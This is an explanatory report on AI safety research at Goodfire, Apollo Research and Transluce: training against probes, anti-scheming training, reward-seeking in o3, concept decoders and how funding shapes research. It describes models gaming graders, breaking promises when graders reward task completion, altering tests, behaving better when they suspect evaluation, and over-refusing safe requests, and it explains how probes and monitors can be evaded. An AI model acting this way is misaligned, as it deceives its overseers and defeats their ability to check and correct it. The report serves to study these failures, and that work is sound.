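The first factor measures how much s would change if sycophancy increased slightly, and the second measures how much sycophancy the activations contain. If the factors are 0.5 and 2, the penalty is λ. The penalty falls to zero if the model stops using the direction, even if the activations still contain it. The shop's model could then recognise that a customer wants to hear that the parcel has left, but this would not make it prefer to say so.

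This kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of the improvement in other abilities. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. But the penalty is also zero if the model stops representing sycophancy along v, for instance because the representation has moved elsewhere. A probe that reads v would then no longer detect sycophancy, even if the model were still sycophantic.

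### The dispute over training against a detector

If training lowers a detector's score only by making the detector miss the behaviour, developers lose a means of oversight and gain false confidence. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Several of Goodfire's methods raise this worry, as did Apollo's plan for a deception detector.

Goodfire's McGrath writes that a model trained directly against a probe will learn to fool it, but that simple changes, above all running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, have so far prevented this. In the hallucination experiment, the grading probes chose corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. This result is direct evidence that training had not made the probes unreliable, though it comes from a single run.

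In *AI 177 part 2 wish you were here*, Mowshowitz accepts that the frozen copy is an improvement but not that it solves the problem. He expects that, with enough training, a model will learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. A commenter replied that any training with an automated grader carries this risk. The model can raise its reward only by writing different text, so it gains nothing by hiding its beliefs from the probe.

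The commenter is right about the mechanism, but the risk still matters. A frozen Gemma can penalise only the falsehoods that its activations mark as doubtful. A false claim to which it assigns high confidence would score well, so training could replace uncertain errors with confident ones.

Another problem is that some researchers want to keep interpretability as an independent test of a finished model. McGrath proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and reserving those that need more, such as AI agents that investigate activations, for the final test. He admits that this is hypothetical and that tools sharing the same assumptions may fail together. For example, if training moved a concept into a form that no linear method could read, new linear probes would be little help.

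### What happened to the detectors

Fel and colleagues test the objection most directly in their November paper. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target. The researchers told the model not to open a file that contained the target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98% of the problems without it.

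The model could take a shortcut even when solving "honestly", because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt. The high success rate therefore does not show that the model had become much better at arithmetic. The change in behaviour did carry over to a chess task with a forbidden answer file, which models with ordinary training opened 99% of the time and models trained with a probe opened at most 0.4% of the time.

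The researchers then compared ways of using the probe. If y is a response, p(y) is the model's probability of writing it and c is the probe's score, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

average of c ∇log p(y) + average of ∇c

Following the first part makes high-scoring responses less common, while following the second changes the activations so that the same response gets a lower score. Developers can leave out the second part by treating c as a fixed number. With a frozen copy, the second part is already zero because training does not change the copy's activations.

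Suppose the shop's model represents a lie as (0, 1) and a probe reads the second number. Training that follows the second part might change the representation to (1, 0). The model could then tell the same lie while the probe reads 0. A new probe fitted to the trained model would detect the lie from the first number.

A second experiment penalised harmful answers from two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows how well the original probes worked before and after training, measured by balanced accuracy for the forbidden file and AUROC for harmful answers. Chance is 0.5 for both.

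| Behaviour | Gradient passes through the probe | Original probe before | Original probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | Yes | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Opening the forbidden file | No | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Harmful answers | Yes | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Harmful answers | No | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

Leaving out the second part of the gradient preserved most of the original probe's accuracy. Where training had damaged the probe, a refitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 for the file and 0.84 to 0.86 for harmful answers. These results support Goodfire's claim that how developers use a probe in training matters a great deal.

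Repeatedly refitting the detector during training can create a different problem, in which the model still represents lying but linear probes can't detect it. Suppose the shop's model represents honest replies as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and lies as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for honest replies and −1 for lies. Fel and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small artificial network when they removed a concept's current direction every ten steps. Linear probes could no longer detect the concept, but a nonlinear probe detected it almost perfectly, and the network continued to use it. Developers of a real model would need to know to check for nonlinear representations like these.

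Refitting also requires labelled examples, and reliable labels for deception are scarce. Fel and colleagues ran the trained models on old transcripts and answers already known to be good or bad. This shows that a model still recognises cheating in text written by others, but not whether a probe would catch a new form of cheating by the trained model.

The harmfulness experiment also supports Mowshowitz's broader warning. A reward from a frozen copy cut the rate of harmful answers from about 70% to 1%, compared with 16 to 19% when training directly through a probe. But the models also refused 14 to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless. The models had exploited the grader through their text, much as he predicted. A confident falsehood that satisfied a hallucination probe would be hard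 to notice, unlike these outputs.

The evidence so far comes from Goodfire's own work, on models that Booth estimates are about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. Many of the harmfulness results come from one run per setting. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate, but larger models may also have more ways to represent the same concept. Fel and colleagues leave this question open. Until someone answers it, a developer who trains with a probe should assume that the probe has become less reliable, and keep other detectors out of training.

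### Monitoring after release

A deployed model needs a detector that is cheap enough to run on every conversation. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) explains that having a second, equally capable model read everything can double the cost of running a service, whereas a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. Goodfire's engineering has moved in this direction. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how to collect activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

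Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes for monitoring conversations often failed on long inputs even when they worked on short ones, and designed new kinds of probe to handle long inputs. If a simple probe averages its score over all tokens, ten suspicious tokens hardly change the result in a session of 100,000, a length an AI agent can easily reach.

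Goodfire now sells its tools through a platform called Silico. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes an early version, a "model design environment" for examining data, changing a model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire built Silico for its own researchers, and according to Cognitive Revolution, customers pay $1,000 a month for it as an AI research agent. Silico includes the tools for debugging data, so a customer can use the same product to shape a model and to monitor it. This is convenient but makes it easy to use the same probe for both jobs.

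Monitoring also matters during evaluations, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Goodfire published two pieces on this evaluation awareness in 2026. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, published in May, concludes that safety measurements are inflated when models say they are being tested. The second piece, dated 4 June, proposed logits as a new monitor, because they can reveal a suspicion that a model seldom puts into words. If a model would continue "This looks like" with "a test" 2% of the time, someone reading its output would see those words in about one run in fifty, but someone reading the logits would see that 2% probability in every run. Logits still reveal only what the model might say, so they could miss a suspicion that it would never express.

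A monitor for deployed agents also has to work even though bad sessions are rare, as the shop's false answers were. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe catches 94% of bad sessions, flags 8.7% of good ones and costs 3 cents per session, while a model that reads every step costs 15 cents.

The table gives the expected results for 100,000 sessions, depending on how many of them are bad.

| Share of sessions that are bad | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
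|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,400 | 7,830 | 55% |
| 1% | 940 | 8,613 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 8,691 | 1% |

If one session in a thousand were bad, staff would have to examine more than 90 alarms to find each real problem. Automatically blocking flagged sessions would stop almost 9% of legitimate work. The monitor would therefore be poorly suited to making final decisions, though it could still be a good first filter.

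For instance, the more expensive model could read only the sessions that the probe flags. In the last row of the table, the probe would cost $3,000 and the second reading about $1,300 if flagged sessions are of average length, for a total of about $4,300. Having the more expensive model read everything would cost $15,000. However, the probe misses six in every hundred bad sessions, and the more expensive model would never read those. If the developer had also trained the monitored model against that probe, the missed sessions might include behaviour that the training had taught it to hide from the probe, so the more expensive model should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions.

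## Late 2025 to 2026: Apollo on the origins of scheming, Transluce on oversight at scale

Goodfire's experiments with probes left it unclear whether training against bad behaviour stops a model from misbehaving or only from getting caught. Apollo Research and OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in September 2025, when they tried to train two models not to scheme.

### Training models not to scheme

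OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting, a technique called deliberative alignment. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and, if it cannot comply, to refuse and alert someone. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from principles would apply them in new situations, whereas a model punished for particular acts might only learn to be more careful.

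They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. For example, the online shop's model might lose a customer's record and deliberately leave this out of its report to the manager. Researchers who had not built the training environments designed the 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

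The training reduced deception much less in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, from 31.4% to 14.2%. In these conversations, a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements use different methods and says it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is evaluation awareness. When the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, the models acted covertly more often, and when they inserted such remarks, the models did so less often. Both anti-scheming training and ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at improving the models' abilities made them better at recognising tests.

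Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 35% of evaluations before training and 98% afterwards, the measured rate of covert action falls from 13% to 0.4%, even though the model would behave just as badly in situations it believed were real. OpenAI thinks growing awareness could explain some of the reduction actually measured. How much is still unknown, so the thirtyfold improvement is good evidence about behaviour in tests but weaker evidence about behaviour in use.

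### Apollo's agenda of May 2026

Apollo Research had spent three years testing finished models for scheming. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it made what it calls the science of scheming its first priority and moved these evaluations to second. It argued that evaluations cannot show what the next generation of models will do, and that predicting this requires studying how behaviour changes as developers scale up training, especially reinforcement learning on long tasks.

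The agenda has two central questions: "Will future models have misaligned preferences by default?" and "Will training against misaligned preferences fail?" Apollo suspects the answer to both may be yes. Long tasks may reward subtle deception, manipulation, rule-breaking and acquiring resources. Correcting a model may also become harder as it gets better at recognising oversight, since it can then learn to behave well only where it expects to be checked. Apollo calls this oversight gaming.

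The anti-scheming study bears directly on the second question because it showed that training can reduce scheming in tests while making the tests less trustworthy. More evaluations of the same kind would not have shown whether scheming had actually declined. Apollo also thought the questions were easier to study than they had been a year before, because models in real training runs had begun to reason at length about oversight. In 2023, Apollo had needed elaborate prompts to produce anything comparable.

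Under this plan, researchers still use evaluations to form hypotheses and to distinguish patterns that recur across developers' models from the quirks of one system. Apollo has also arranged a pilot in which six of its researchers will assess models from inside OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

A separate monitoring team builds Watcher, a product meant to help companies supervise the coding agents they use by blocking harmful actions and letting staff analyse failures afterwards. The May update describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability, which made up half of Apollo's original plan.

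### Measuring reward-seeking

One way a model could acquire the wrong aim by default is by learning to please its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during reinforcement learning. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI call this reward-seeking and have studied it in o3 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it usually produces good behaviour. If the shop's grader rewards polite, correct answers, a model that aims to help customers and a model that aims for high scores will give the same replies. Their replies will differ only when the grader rewards something the shop does not want.

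When a prompt describes such a conflict, capable models tend to recognise it as a test. In one of the team's attempts, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore used further training to change what the model believed. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, including style guides, training manuals and meeting transcripts, written as though the belief were true. The documents described what the grader and others wanted but never how AI models responded, so that the model could not copy a described behaviour.

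Most of the beliefs concerned trivial choices in writing Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. Teaching the model only about the grader's taste did not work, because the model might assume that users shared it. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers solved this by always teaching two opposed preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants feature f and some other party wants the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

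gap = logit R(grader wants f) − logit R(other party wants f)

Here R is the share of a copy's answers that contain f, and logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps rates comparable when one is near 0% or 100% and has little room to change further.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually pointed to the party the model was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that version, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the sign of a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

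In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues looked for such changes across four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too, so this comparison is the best evidence that the change concerned the grader in particular. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

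A second experiment gave the model a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column applies the formula above to the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
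|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one published example, the late checkpoint's reasoning cited the leadership's view that any broken commitment was a serious failure, then concluded that the grader would only run tests on the code, and ended with a plan to make the promise and break it. The checkpoints differed in a similar way on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

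The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that learning the grader rewards finished tasks made it dishonest. The opposite belief made a mostly dishonest model mostly honest. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the model's honesty had come to depend on what it thought the grader rewarded. It also suggests that the late checkpoint already assumed graders reward finished tasks, which may well have been true in this training run.

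Models that had learned to cheat gave similar results. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks they could pass by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Apollo and OpenAI had not trained the cheating versions, and the documents did not mention altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter tests.

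The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, short programming tasks and checkpoints that OpenAI never released in that form. The method needed much adjustment before it worked, so a gap near zero in a new model could mean that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to implant the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues worry that future models may notice implanted beliefs.

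Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler but might have missed the change. On another set of tests, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned graders at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32% of transcripts. As a third source of evidence, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Apollo's method doesn't use model internals, though it addresses a question close to the one Apollo had once hoped interpretability would answer.

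### Why training spreads a trait

The o3 study measured a trend but did not explain it. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposed a framework for such explanations called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training "should" produce with quantities that researchers can measure and dispute.

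The idea resembles population genetics, where a gene can spread because it happens to sit near a useful one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, borrows a formula from that field, the Price equation, to track traits that the reward never targets. For a trait that is visible in the text, one form of the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with the trait tend to gain probability.

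Suppose the shop's model gives four equally likely replies, two correct and two wrong. Training multiplies the probability of each correct reply by 1.5 and of each wrong reply by 0.5. The model reasoned about its grader in only one of the four replies, which was correct. The share of replies with such reasoning rises from 25% to 37.5%, although the reward depended only on correctness. If reasoning about the grader keeps accompanying correct answers, it will keep becoming more common.

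A trait measured in the model's activations needs a second term, because training can change both how often the model writes a reply and how it represents that reply. Goodfire's researchers had split the training signal from a probe in the same way, and found that leaving out the part that changes representations kept training from undermining the probe.

The most important issue for Apollo's first question is the effect of more varied training. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, it dominates by the end of training if there is enough variety. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

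To see why, suppose each success doubles the odds of whatever strategy produced it, and training consists of 20 successes. If they all come from one kind of task, the odds of a habit suited to that task and of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants can each double 20 times, so the general strategy never catches up. If the successes come from 20 different kinds of task, the odds of each habit double only once, while those of the general strategy can still double 20 times. Its odds then grow about 500,000-fold relative to those of any one habit.

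This argument explains why general strategies should beat narrow habits, but seeking reward is not the only general strategy. Doing what the developer intends also works on every kind of task, as long as the grader rewards it. Which strategy wins must then depend on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something unintended. A developer acting on this research would therefore do better to look for grader errors than to make training less varied.

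Apollo Research reports that the framework held across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. However, explaining how a trait spread in a completed run is easier than predicting which trait will spread in the next one, and Apollo's agenda ultimately requires prediction.

### Transluce's plan for oversight assistants

Apollo's researchers infer a model's motives by changing its beliefs and watching what it does. Transluce has tried the more direct approach of training a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations.

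This is part of a broader plan that Jacob Steinhardt set out in his early 2026 essay on oversight assistants. He sorts the work by the question someone wants answered and the material that might contain the answer. The table applies his scheme to the shop's model.

| Question | Outputs | Activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which replies contradicted the warehouse record? | What does each active neuron respond to? | Which examples concern late parcels? |
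| What could happen? | Which questions would lead the model to lie? | Which inputs would activate a "deception" feature? | Which examples would teach the model to lie? |
| Why did it happen? | Does the answer change if the question does? | Which features led to the word "left"? | Which examples taught the model this answer? |

Transluce's earlier tools each covered one or two of these cells. The investigator agents search for what could happen in a model's outputs, and the neuron descriptions cover what happened in its activations. Steinhardt expects progress in one cell to help with others, since good descriptions of neurons make it easier to work out which neurons caused an answer. He eventually wants to combine the tools in a single assistant that helps a person make a vague worry precise, then returns an answer with evidence. He also hopes that specialised assistants would let groups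 outside the largest companies do leading work on oversight without needing the most capable models.

### How predictive concept decoders work

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt so far to answer the "why" questions. Earlier automated systems used ordinary chatbots to form and test hypotheses about a network. Huang and colleagues instead trained a system specifically for the task, on the principle that someone who understands a model's activations should be able to predict what comes next.

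The system has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the activations x of the model under study at one layer and reduces them to a few concepts:

x′ = M · TopK(E x + b)

As in an SAE, E and b turn activations into concept strengths. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and M turns the result back into a vector. The researchers used a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and kept 16 for each token.

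The decoder is a language model that receives x′ in place of the original text, along with a question in plain language. It starts as a copy of the model under study, Llama 3.1 8B, with a small set of extra trainable weights, so in effect a version of Llama learns to explain Llama's activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it cannot tailor its concepts to it. Because the decoder works from x′ rather than the full activations, a person can trace each answer back to a short list of concepts.

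Training first uses ordinary web pages, which need no labels. The researchers cut passages into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. Training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x′)

where sₜ is the token at position t of the third piece and x′ stands for all the compressed activations. The concepts survive only if they help with this prediction. In a second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

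The limit on the number of concepts makes answers easier to check but can discard important information. Suppose the shop's model is writing its false reply about the parcel, and the encoder finds "delivery" at strength 3, "past events" at 2, "apology" at 0.5 and "contradicts the record" at 0.4. With k = 2, the decoder receives only "delivery" and "past events", so it cannot report the contradiction.

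### What the decoders revealed

Huang and colleagues tested the system on behaviour that Llama described badly when asked. In one test, the user asked for a prime number that Llama could not give unaided, such as the 9,950th, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually answered with a made-up mathematical trick. The decoder, which read Llama's activations on the user's message, revealed the hint far more often, especially when the researchers removed the limit on concepts.

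In another test, the researchers used jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests and checked whether the decoder could identify what Llama was about to do. When requests were presented as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. For a more complicated disguise, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

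These two results share a weakness. The activations on a user's message contain information about the message itself, including the words "top-secret shortcut", so the decoder might be recovering the prompt's content without detecting how Llama used it. That could still help someone monitor for jailbreaks, but it would not explain Llama's behaviour.

A third test avoids this problem. The researchers gave Llama the message "Hi." and used steering to add one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. No text mentioned the concept, so the decoder could identify it only from the activations. It named the concept much more often than Llama did, and more often than LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads activations without first reducing them to concepts. This is the most convincing of the three results because the decoder had never trained on steered activations, though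 an injected concept is much simpler than an intention.

SAEs trained on the same data were better than the encoder at finding concepts directly relevant to the injected ones. The average quality of the encoder's concepts, scored with Transluce's method for neuron descriptions, also stopped improving at around 100 million tokens of training text, and SAEs with 50 active concepts overtook it. SAEs trained to preserve a model's output, which Apollo's interpretability researchers introduced in 2024, levelled off in the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting output may be too easy for the encoder to keep learning new concepts. The levelling off matters for Steinhardt's plan, which relies on turning ever more compute into better understanding.

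The decoder also made claims that are hard to check. Llama's refusals of 50 harmful requests usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts, which the researchers call corroboration and not proof. The same description also mentioned full stops and future events, so the concept may be active on all sorts of text. The question also invited an answer about self-interest.

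The evidence is stronger in a familiar case. When Llama wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, the decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Transluce had already shown in 2024 that suppressing date-related neurons could correct this kind of error. The decoder's answer is credible here mainly because of that earlier experiment, and a similar intervention on the "legal" concept would be a good test of the claim about refusals.

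### Objections and replies

Readers of Steinhardt's essay raised objections that apply to the whole plan. His argument depends on answers being hard to find but easy to check, and one reader pointed to cases where they are also hard to check. A model might cheat on a programming task so cleverly that expert programmers miss it, or quietly do poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that such behaviour should break down into simpler concepts that people can check one by one, and that a good enough assistant could learn how the concepts combine.

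This hope about how networks are organised resembles Nick Cammarata's expectation that deception consists of recognisable building blocks. Neel Nanda's answer to him, that several harmless-looking parts may be dangerous only in combination, applies here too. In that case, checking the parts would leave out the difficult step of checking how they combine.

The same reader asked whether the tools would survive if developers trained models against them. To him, it seemed a bad idea to penalise unwanted concepts in a concept decoder, but fixing problems found by investigator agents might be safe. Using the tools only for audits would be safer still, he thought, but would make them much less useful. Steinhardt agreed with most of this, and added that rewarding and punishing outputs may not be the best way to align models in future. Tracing a behaviour to the training data that caused it looked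 to him like a promising alternative. Goodfire's later work on preference data partly supports him. Goodfire removed several unwanted behaviours this way, but could not trace sycophancy in OLMo to any identifiable group of examples.

The reader's last worry was that a capable model would learn to deceive its overseer, even one that was superhuman at its task. Steinhardt answered that a sufficiently powerful overseer should catch this. He also argued that the overseer could be much smaller than the model it watches, and so less likely to develop strange behaviour of its own. Transluce's tools do not yet show that a small overseer can understand a much larger model. The neuron explainer and the concept decoder are both based on Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the model they explain.

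### Harms to users

Transluce has also turned to harms that do not require a model to hide anything, such as a chatbot openly agreeing with a user's delusions out of an ordinary tendency to please. Transluce's investigator agents had already found models encouraging self-harm and reinforcing delusions. Those findings showed that such replies could occur, but not how often vulnerable people receive them.

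Transluce says in a recruitment notice that it studies how chatbots and AI companions affect mental health and child safety. It uses AI models called user simulators to play the part of a user, so researchers can test a chatbot over a whole conversation without exposing a real person to harm. AI judges then grade the conversations against rubrics. Transluce plans to develop these evaluations with clinicians, social scientists, people affected by these issues, and safety researchers at the leading AI companies. It also plans studies with human participants to check whether the evaluations measure the right things.

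This outside help is essential because an AI judge may classify harm differently from a clinician. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 simulated conversations, and clinicians agree about 40 of them. To estimate how many harmful conversations the judge missed, the clinicians also read 100 of the 950 it didn't flag. They find two harmful ones, which suggests that it missed about 19 in all. The judge would be right about 80% of its flags but would catch only about two-thirds of the harmful conversations.

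Even then, the figures would come from simulated users. A simulator may express distress more openly than a frightened teenager would, or give up on a subject sooner. Whether a reply did harm can also depend on what the person does weeks later, which no transcript records. Steinhardt argued for oversight assistants on the grounds that AI failures are easier to check than to find, but for these harms, checking may be harder.

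## How funders and clients bear on what each organisation studies

Goodfire funds its research with venture capital and sales, Transluce mostly with donations, and Apollo Research with a mix that has changed over time.

| Organisation | Investors and donors | Clients | Ties to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Venture investors: $7 million in 2024, $50 million in 2025, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion | Companies that build or use AI models, such as Rakuten | Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025; OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in 2026 |
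| Apollo Research | Seven philanthropic sources by May 2024; investors in a seed round announced in January 2026, with some philanthropy continuing | The UK's AI Security Institute; companies that use coding agents | Joint research with OpenAI |
| Transluce | Donors; its own earnings supply about 20% of its funding | The EU AI Office; users of its tools | 32% of 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees |

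Transluce gave the 20% figure in an appeal on the donation platform Manifund, where it hoped to raise $2 million of an $11 million target. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its existing research, 15% on testing new models and studying harms of acute public concern, 10% on governance, 10% on new subjects such as failures involving several AI agents, and 5% on overheads. Most of the money would go to general methods rather than any particular harm. Transluce also told donors that it hoped to grow its earnings into a sustainable business, and that donations would let it keep serving the public even when this conflicted with commercial incentives.

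### What investors, donors and clients should want

If investors influence an organisation's research, the research should move towards faults that customers will pay to fix. An online shop, for example, would pay to stop its model from giving false delivery dates, because its customers complain about them. Donors don't need a return, so their influence should favour research on harms that no customer would pay to prevent, such as catastrophes that may be years away and harms to the public that cost the seller of a model very little. The shop has no commercial reason to fund a study of whether some future model could deceive its developers.

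A developer that gives outside researchers access wants help with the models it is training, and it may want some control over what the public learns. It could therefore influence the subject, scope and publication of the research.

The three organisations' choices roughly fit these predictions. Goodfire worked on personal data and hallucinations, Apollo on scheming, and Transluce on self-harm and delusions. But Goodfire has also studied evaluation awareness, which few ordinary companies would pay for, and one of Transluce's best-known findings was that o3 made up claims about running code, an ordinary product fault. Goodfire's search for biomarkers fits neither prediction, since its partners in that work want to learn from a model rather than repair it.

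The match between funders' interests and organisations' research agendas is weak evidence that funders shape the research, because founders choose their funders. Founders who worry about catastrophe will apply to donors who share the worry, and those who want to sell tools will look for investors, so the same pattern would appear even if no funder ever changed anyone's plans. Better evidence comes from cases in which an organisation's funding changed but its people did not, or in which several organisations worked with the same client.

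### Apollo before and after its conversion

Apollo's early dependence on donations had a clearer limiting effect on its size than on what it studied. Apollo Research (2024) reported after its first year that fundraising had taken up a significant part of its leaders' time, at the expense of research. It had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, but it could not match industry salaries or make offers quickly enough, and some candidates it wanted took industry jobs instead.

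Work on deception also had an early client in the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, which contracted Apollo to build tests for deceptive capabilities. A government can want protection from a catastrophe that no company would pay to study, so donors and clients differ less in what they will fund than the simple predictions suggest.

When Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, it argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. It expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market, which it wanted to shape. The venture fund 50Y led the seed round, in which investors offered more money than Apollo accepted. Apollo set up a separate product team and said that philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and some of its research. The new company bought the intellectual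 property it needed from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside valuer, so that investors would not get donor-funded work for free.

Investors do not appear to have redirected Apollo's research from scheming to faults that trouble ordinary customers, since Apollo made the science of scheming its first priority four months after the conversion. The clearest commercial addition was Watcher, its product for supervising coding agents. Companies have an obvious reason to pay for this, because an agent that deletes the wrong files does immediate damage. Apollo argues that such tools should also help with more capable systems. That may be true of the monitoring software, but it is less certain for a detector built around the mistakes agents make today.

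Interpretability disappeared from Apollo's agenda, but probably not because of the conversion. Its interpretability researchers were publishing from Goodfire by June 2025, seven months before Apollo announced the conversion. Apollo had told its donors since 2023 that it might convert, so some staff may have acted on that expectation, but there is no evidence that they did. A more plausible financial reason is that Apollo had difficulty matching industry salaries, though it described this problem a year before the researchers moved and did not connect it with them.

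This comparison is a weak test of investors' influence because less than a year has passed, donors still pay for part of the work, and Apollo says it chose investors who support its mission. The pressure to earn revenue usually grows when a company has to raise money again. Apollo has tried to prepare for this by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this, so mission directors held a third of them, and they will hold the same share if the board grows to six. They can object to a change of direction, but the other directors can outvote them unless the company's rules give them further powers. The first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been an official adviser to Apollo since at least April 2024, so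 he knows the research well but is not a complete outsider.

### The same researchers at Goodfire

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey hardly changed their research subject, parameter decomposition, when they moved from Apollo, which relied on donations, to Goodfire, which relied on venture capital. They published the first method at Apollo in January 2025 and decomposed a whole language model at Goodfire in April 2026. The later result would not sell as a product, because ordinary fine-tuning was still the better way to edit the model.

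This suggests that investors will pay for more than quick fixes. When it announced its $150 million round, Goodfire described itself as a research lab at its roots and promised to keep investing in basic research. But Goodfire presumably hired these researchers because it wanted this work. Better units would improve every tool it sells, so investors could support the research for purely commercial reasons. The comparison shows that venture capital can pay for basic research, but it may still affect which basic research gets done.

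Investors may have affected how much interpretability research focuses on deception. In 2024, Apollo's interpretability team had two priorities, testing methods for detecting strategic deception from a model's internals and continuing fundamental research. The researchers' main papers at Goodfire continued the fundamental research. Goodfire has since used probes against cheating and sycophancy but, unlike Apollo, has not made detecting scheming central to its agenda. A division of labour between the two organisations could explain this difference as well as investors' influence could.

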